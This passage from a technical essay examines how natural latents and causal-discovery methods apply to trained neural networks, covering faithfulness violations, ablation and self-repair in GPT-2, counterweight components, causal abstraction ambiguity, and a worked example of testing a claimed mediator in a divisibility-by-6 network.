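Rare events also limit the theorem's guarantee, which assumes that Alice and Bob assign exactly the same probabilities to the observations. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) shows that approximate agreement is not enough. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are strings of a million random bits. Alice is almost certain that they are independent, and Bob is almost certain that they are identical, but each gives the other's view a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰. The divergence between their distributions is only about 50 bits in either direction. Yet a constant is a natural latent for Alice and the whole string is one for Bob, both with errors of about a billionth of a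 bit, so their latents differ by a million bits.

In this example, 50 bits does seem a large difference, since a single observation would show who was right, and the post itself suggests that another measure of closeness might work better. But two investigators who learn from different samples will rarely agree exactly, so they need a version of the theorem that holds even when they disagree. In *Natural latents*, the online version of their paper, Wentworth and Lorell say that this is true of a variant based on Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that considers every computable hypothesis.

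### Searching for a latent

An investigator usually has only the observed variables and has to find the latent. Redundancy makes it hard to infer the latent from a graph of independencies. Suppose three observed variables all determine Λ. Any two of them are then independent given the third, because the third reveals Λ. FCI, which looks for hidden common causes, would delete the edges between them for the same reason as PC. The order-independent version would return no edges, so its output would show no sign of a common cause.

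If the observed variables are noisy copies of the same bit, each with a flip rate of 1 percent, two of them have 0.86 bits of mutual information, which falls to 0.04 bits given a third copy. A large enough sample reveals the remaining dependence, but the sample must be larger when the copies are more accurate. Tetrad methods avoid conditioning on the other observed variables, but they also face near-violations of faithfulness when correlations are close to 1.

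*Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) describes a method for exact natural latents that doesn't need faithfulness. The method uses an idea that Gács and Körner published in 1973. It links a value of X₁ to a value of X₂ whenever the two can occur together. The links divide the values into connected groups, and the group's label is the most informative variable that one can compute from either X₁ or X₂ alone. The coin example has two groups, one for each value of Λ. The investigator then only has to check that X₁ and X₂ are independent given the label.

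This method depends only on which combinations are possible, so a little noise makes it fail. Suppose X₂ copies a fair bit X₁ 99 percent of the time and is an independent fair bit otherwise. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* calculates that X₁ and X₂ still share 0.955 bits. But all four combinations can occur, so there is only one group, and its label carries no information.

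Resampling is less fragile. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* describes how to construct a latent by drawing a new value for each observed variable from its distribution given the others. In the coin example, one draws a new X₁ given X₂ and a new X₂ given X₁. Each new value contains the original Λ and a fresh coin flip independent of the data. The construction requires the joint distribution of the observed variables, or a good model of it, but no graph. The paper describes the construction's errors as competitive with the best possible, under a strong form of redundancy.

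Because of the fresh coin flips, neither X₁ nor X₂ determines the new latent. It satisfies redundancy only in a weaker, stochastic sense, which requires I(Λ; X₁ | X₂) and I(Λ; X₂ | X₁) to be small but allows Λ to contain irrelevant noise. In this example, one can discard the noise, but whether that is always possible without making the errors much larger is an open problem. In 2025, Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof that it is, but they withdrew it after finding what *Natural latents* calls a fatal flaw. The weaker definition still conflicts with faithfulness, because it directly requires two of the three conditional dependencies to be close to zero.

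## Approximate independence in trained neural networks

In some ways, a trained neural network is the easiest system to apply these methods to. The variables are activations, the numbers that the network's units output for a given input. An investigator can record every variable, run the network on as many inputs as they like, determine the order of the variables from the network's connections, and set any variable to a chosen value.

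A network's wiring alone isn't very informative, because nearly every unit in a layer feeds nearly every unit in the next. Interpretability researchers therefore look for circuits, small sets of components that account for some behaviour, and for mediators, internal variables that carry a recognisable piece of information from the input to the answer. But near-violations of faithfulness are likely, because networks are deterministic, they often store the same information in several places, and some of their components offset the effects of others.

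### Conditioning on a layer

In a feed-forward network, the input determines the first layer, the first layer determines the second, and so on. All the randomness comes from the choice of input. Once we know every activation in one layer, all later activations are constants, and a constant is independent of everything. (In a language model, the layer has to include the activations at every position in the text that later layers can read.)

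D-separation, Geiger, Verma and Pearl's extension of d-separation, covers this case. *On the Logic of Causal Models* (Geiger and Pearl, 2013, originally from 1988) gives an early version called ID-separation. Under ID-separation, a set blocks a path if it does so under d-separation or if it determines the value of a variable on the path that is outside the set. To find the determined variables, one starts with the conditioning set, adds every deterministic variable whose parents are all in the set, and repeats. If the conditioning set is a full layer, this procedure eventually adds every later unit.

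*A Graph-Based Inference Method for Conditional Independence* (2013) describes a way to run the test by rewiring the graph. The method replaces the arrows out of each deterministic variable outside the conditioning set with arrows from that variable's parents. In a neural network, every arrow then starts at an input or at a unit in the conditioning set.

The PC algorithm would do badly on a trained network because a hidden unit's parents fully determine its value, just as charge and fuel determine whether the car starts. PC deletes every edge that leaves a hidden unit, however large the weight, as long as the unit's parents are still among its neighbours.

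Researchers rarely condition on a whole layer, which can have thousands of units, but even a few dozen activations may closely predict another. If we round activations to finitely many values, this predictability produces near-violations of faithfulness in the same way as an approximate natural latent does.

Partial correlation can fail in the opposite direction. Let A be a standard Gaussian activation, and let two units in the next layer compute

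C = max(0, A), D = max(0, −A).

A determines both C and D, so they are independent given A. Their correlation is −0.47. Regressing either on A leaves the same residual, |A|/2 minus a constant, so their partial correlation given A is exactly 1. An investigator who relied on partial correlation would infer a very strong direct connection between two units in the same layer.

No published study seems to have run conditional independence tests on a trained network's activations and compared the resulting graph with the wiring. Some researchers have applied other causal discovery methods to activations.

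### Graphs learned from activations

*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) introduces CircuitLasso, a linear regression that predicts each component's activation from those in earlier layers, with a penalty that sets small coefficients to zero. The remaining coefficients are the edges, and the order of the layers gives their directions. Because the activations are deterministic, the residual is only the error of the linear approximation, not noise as in an ordinary linear model. Yin and colleagues therefore don't appeal to the theorems that guarantee a correct graph.

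On 17 tasks from a benchmark of small transformers with known circuits, CircuitLasso made an average of 3.2 errors per circuit, compared with 3.0 for the best intervention-based method, and took a third of the time. Missed edges made up 81 percent of its errors, but also at least 72 percent of those made by the intervention-based methods. Passive measurement did about as well as intervention here, although networks built around a known circuit may contain less redundancy than ordinary ones.

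Yin and colleagues also applied the method to GPT-2 small, an early language model, using features from sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that represents a layer's activations as a combination of a few features, often interpretable, from a large dictionary. The graph contained a feature for words ending in "-self" in each of layers 8 to 12. If these features were exact copies, any one would screen off the others. The regression would not identify which copy a later feature depends on either, because splitting a coefficient between two copies changes neither the fit nor the penalty. Nobody seems to have measured how close these features are to exact copies.

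The graph also linked "-self" to hunger and thirst. Yin and colleagues call this link spurious and suggest that the two often occur in the same sentences. Such a link reflects the choice of text rather than the network's computation.

In *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*, Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026) draw stronger conclusions from weaker evidence. They trained sparse autoencoders on layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium and learned a graph over the 64 most active features for each of three reasoning benchmarks. To check the graphs, they set well-connected features to zero, which changed downstream features 5.7 times as much as setting randomly chosen features to zero.

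However, their formula sets the feature to zero in the fitted linear equations, not in GPT-2, so the result shows only that features with many outgoing edges in the fitted graph have large effects there. The arrows also can't represent causal effects inside GPT-2, because the autoencoder computes all the features in parallel from the same layer. They can reflect common causes in earlier layers, or the autoencoder's rule that exactly 13 of its 256 features are active on any input. Under that rule, the number of active features among any 255 determines whether the remaining one is active.

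In *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026) try to learn the mediators themselves. They assume that neurons influence each other only through a small number of latent factors. Each factor must receive input from at least one neuron that feeds no other factor, and must be the only factor feeding at least one neuron. They prove that, under these assumptions and faithfulness, one can recover which neurons each factor connects.

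They then trained five small networks to decide whether a number below one million is divisible by 6, and fitted three factors to the 96 hidden activations. One factor had an average correlation of 0.80 with whether the number was even. On a measure that also captures nonlinear relations, the scores were 0.55 for divisibility by 6 and 0.32 for divisibility by 3, compared with at most 0.14 for irrelevant properties such as divisibility by 7.

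This is good evidence that the activations contain information about evenness. But a deterministic network violates faithfulness, so the theorem does not guarantee that the factors are the ones the network uses. Changing a factor and seeing whether the network's answer changes as predicted would test this, but Saulus and colleagues leave that experiment for future work.

### Backups and counterweights

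Interventions avoid some of these problems. Setting a unit to a new value shows whether later units respond to it, even if the unit never varies independently on natural inputs. The most common intervention is ablation, which removes a component's output, usually by setting it to zero. But other components can make up for the loss, which researchers call self-repair.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studies a well-known example in GPT-2 small. In a sentence where Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone, the model should continue with "Mary". Three attention heads, components that move information between positions in the text, help produce the name. The model scores "Mary" 2.57 above "John", and removing all three changes this margin by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage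 as the sum of the individual effects.

This has the same structure as the window and thermostat example. The three heads affect the answer both directly and through the backups, and the two effects nearly cancel. Holding the heating fixed revealed the window's direct effect. Gong and colleagues similarly removed the three heads while freezing the backups they had identified at their original outputs, and the margin fell sharply.

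The backups are harder to find. Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup can have the same activation, derivative and single-ablation effect as an irrelevant component, so no score based on these measurements can separate the two. Their method therefore ablates each candidate once with the three main heads present and once with them removed, and ranks the candidates by how much the effect grows.

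A randomly chosen backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the best score that used only the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage gave a figure of about 40 percent, so the method depends on which heads are removed. Its main limitation is therefore that the investigator must already know the main heads. Without this knowledge, a search of GPT-2 small's 144 heads would have to cover 10,296 pairs or 487,344 triples.

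Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that most self-repair isn't a response to damage at all. They asked four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the total effect on the verdict. Instead of deleting this signal, they varied its strength λ from 1, its normal value, through 0, where it no longer distinguishes true from false, to −1, its value for the opposite verdict. They found that the contribution of a later component to the correct verdict was roughly

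own + γλ,

where "own" and γ are constants for that component. If γ is negative, the component is a counterweight. It opposes the main signal all the time, and removing the signal also removes the opposition, which looks like repair.

Of 81 later components, 68 had a γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the contributions at intermediate strengths fairly well, with R² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. The proportion of counterweights may not be typical, because Ahmad and colleagues chose components whose output weights favour or suppress words for true and false.

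In the intact model λ is 1, so a component contributes own + γ. If the two terms nearly cancel, the component seems irrelevant although it responds strongly to the main signal. A single ablation of the component would not reveal the cancellation.

Gong and colleagues regard the backups as dormant until something removes the main heads, while Ahmad and colleagues found that seven of the ten heads they could test in the same GPT-2 circuit were counterweights. The straight-line response favours the second account, at least within the normal range of activations. Under either account, a small ablation effect is weak evidence that a component doesn't matter.

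### Removing a neuron and replacing its value

An ablation can also have a large effect for the wrong reason. Goodfire, an interpretability company, removed 18 neurons from a language model and changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". Removing 18 random neurons had little effect. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked what such a demonstration establishes, using groups of 12 neurons in smaller models. Each group has only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz could test them all.

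In one experiment, a model with 0.6 billion parameters chose which of two cities was a country's capital. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced its margin for the correct answer by 27 percent, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 activations with their values from other questions also had almost no effect. The neurons hardly varied between questions, with a typical deviation of 0.12 around a typical size of 2.53.

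Zero is far outside these neurons' normal range, so passive measurement would never have shown what happens there. The network depends on the neurons having roughly their usual values, but the small differences in those values between questions have almost no effect on its answer. To look for a mediator between the question and the answer, an investigator should therefore replace activations with values from other inputs rather than with zero.

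Yavuz's other experiment used two-step questions, such as "What is the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands?" The intermediate step is France, and the answer is Paris. Yavuz copied the activations of 12 neurons from a run on the one-step question, whose answer is France, into a run on the two-step question. The table shows how often the model then preferred the intermediate step. It never did so when random neurons were used instead.

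| Model | Questions flipped by all 12 neurons | Of these, questions that two non-overlapping subsets could each flip |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 7 |

So for many of these questions, there is no unique set of neurons that matters. Alternative subsets were more common when the model was less confident, although Yavuz chose the confidence cut-off after seeing some of the data. Copying activations from an unrelated two-step question also reduced the margin substantially, so part of the effect is disruption that doesn't depend on what the neurons represent.

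### One network, many abstractions

Even perfect interventions may leave several explanations of a network possible. Researchers often formalise an explanation as a causal abstraction. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) defines this as requiring a map from the network's states to the states of a simpler algorithm. Intervening on the network and then mapping the result must give the same outcome as mapping the intervention and then carrying it out in the algorithm.

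Suppose a network's last hidden layer contains three numbers, a, b and c, and its output is their sum. One algorithm computes a + b and then adds c, while another computes b + c and then adds a. Each has an intermediate variable that the other lacks, and both pass every intervention test exactly. The network computes neither sum first, because it adds all three numbers at once.

This also happens in trained networks. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports that small networks contain many circuits that reproduce the behaviour perfectly, and that any circuit has several valid interpretations. Some of this ambiguity is unavoidable, because an explanation depends on the chosen level of detail. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that every circuit is trivially an interpretation of itself.

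The ambiguity is worst when the map can be any function. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) discusses a result by Sutter and colleagues under which any algorithm counts as implemented in a network. It replies that such a map may be all one can ask for when explaining one behaviour of one network at one time, but that people almost always want a compact explanation that also holds for new cases. This seems right, but it means that the interventions alone do not determine which explanation to accept. Allowing only linear maps would exclude many of the rival explanations, but would require assuming in advance how the network stores information.

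### From a measured pattern to a claimed mediator

The divisibility task is simple enough to trace one inference in full. Suppose a network correctly decides whether each number below one million is divisible by 6. An investigator finds an activation M that is high for even numbers and low for odd ones, and wants to claim that M mediates the effect of the number's last digit on the network's answer. The figures below are exact calculations for such a network, not experimental results.

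1. **Choose the variables.** The last digit and the answer share 0.19 bits of information. Given whether the number is even, they share less than a billionth of a bit, so evenness appears to be a mediator. But if the investigator had used the whole number instead of its last digit, 0.46 bits would remain, because the answer also depends on divisibility by 3. The claim therefore holds only for this choice of variables.

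2. **Choose the inputs.** The same network gives different results on different ranges of numbers, each sampled uniformly:

| Numbers | Information between last digit and answer, in bits | The same, given evenness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 9 | 0.72 | 0.49 |
| 0 to 99 | 0.20 | 0.004 |
| 0 to 999,999 | 0.19 | less than 0.000000001 |

For single-digit numbers, evenness is a poor mediator because the last digit is the whole number. For six-digit numbers, the other five digits make the remainder on division by 3 almost perfectly random, whatever the last digit is. The independence therefore comes from the inputs as much as from the network.

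3. **Choose a tolerance for independence.** For numbers below 100, a tolerance of 0.01 bits would accept evenness as a mediator. A test at the 5 percent level would reject it 80 percent of the time with about 2,200 random draws. More data cannot settle the matter, because the investigator can run the network as often as they like, and any nonzero dependence eventually becomes significant. They have to decide how much dependence is too much.

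4. **Choose how finely to read M.** M is a real number, and it may differ slightly for every input. Its exact value would then identify the input, and the last digit and the answer would both be constant given M. Almost any activation with distinct values would pass this test. Rounding M to "high" and "low" makes the test meaningful, but the cut-off is another choice, and a finer one might let in information about divisibility by 3.

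5. **Move from the data to the network.** The investigator could have computed evenness by hand, and it would have passed all the same tests. So would an activation that no later layer reads. To show that the network uses M, they could run it on 15 and replace M with its value from a run on 16. If M carries evenness, the answer should change to "divisible", because 15 is divisible by 3. As a control, they could do the same with 13, where the answer should not change.

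Step 5 also relies on assumptions. A high M may never occur together with the other activations for 15, so the network's response to that combination may reveal little about how it normally works. If the answer doesn't change, M might be unused, or the network might also store evenness elsewhere, in which case the investigator would have to replace several activations at once without knowing in advance which ones. If the answer does change, M may still be only one of several sufficient mediators.

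*LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) sets out a stricter protocol for language models. The proposed mediator must predict the outcome before the decisive text appears. Removing the mediator must harm performance more than comparable sham removals do, and inserting its correct value into a failed attempt must rescue the attempt more often than inserting a random value. The effect must also exceed that of the strongest sham by a clear margin. These controls help rule out general disruption, but researchers must again choose a threshold, in this case for what counts as a "clear margin".

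Even if M passed every test, evenness would not be a natural latent here, because the last digit determines it but the answer does not. A number can be odd or even when the answer is "not divisible", so knowing the answer leaves an average of 0.81 bits of uncertainty about evenness. Two separate groups of neurons in the same layer might be a better place to look for redundancy, since both could encode evenness.

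Wentworth and Lorell cite the similarity of internal representations across different AI systems as evidence that such systems converge on common concepts. That similarity motivates their theory, but it does not measure the mediation or redundancy errors that the theory uses. Apparently, no published paper has estimated these errors for a proposed latent in a trained network.
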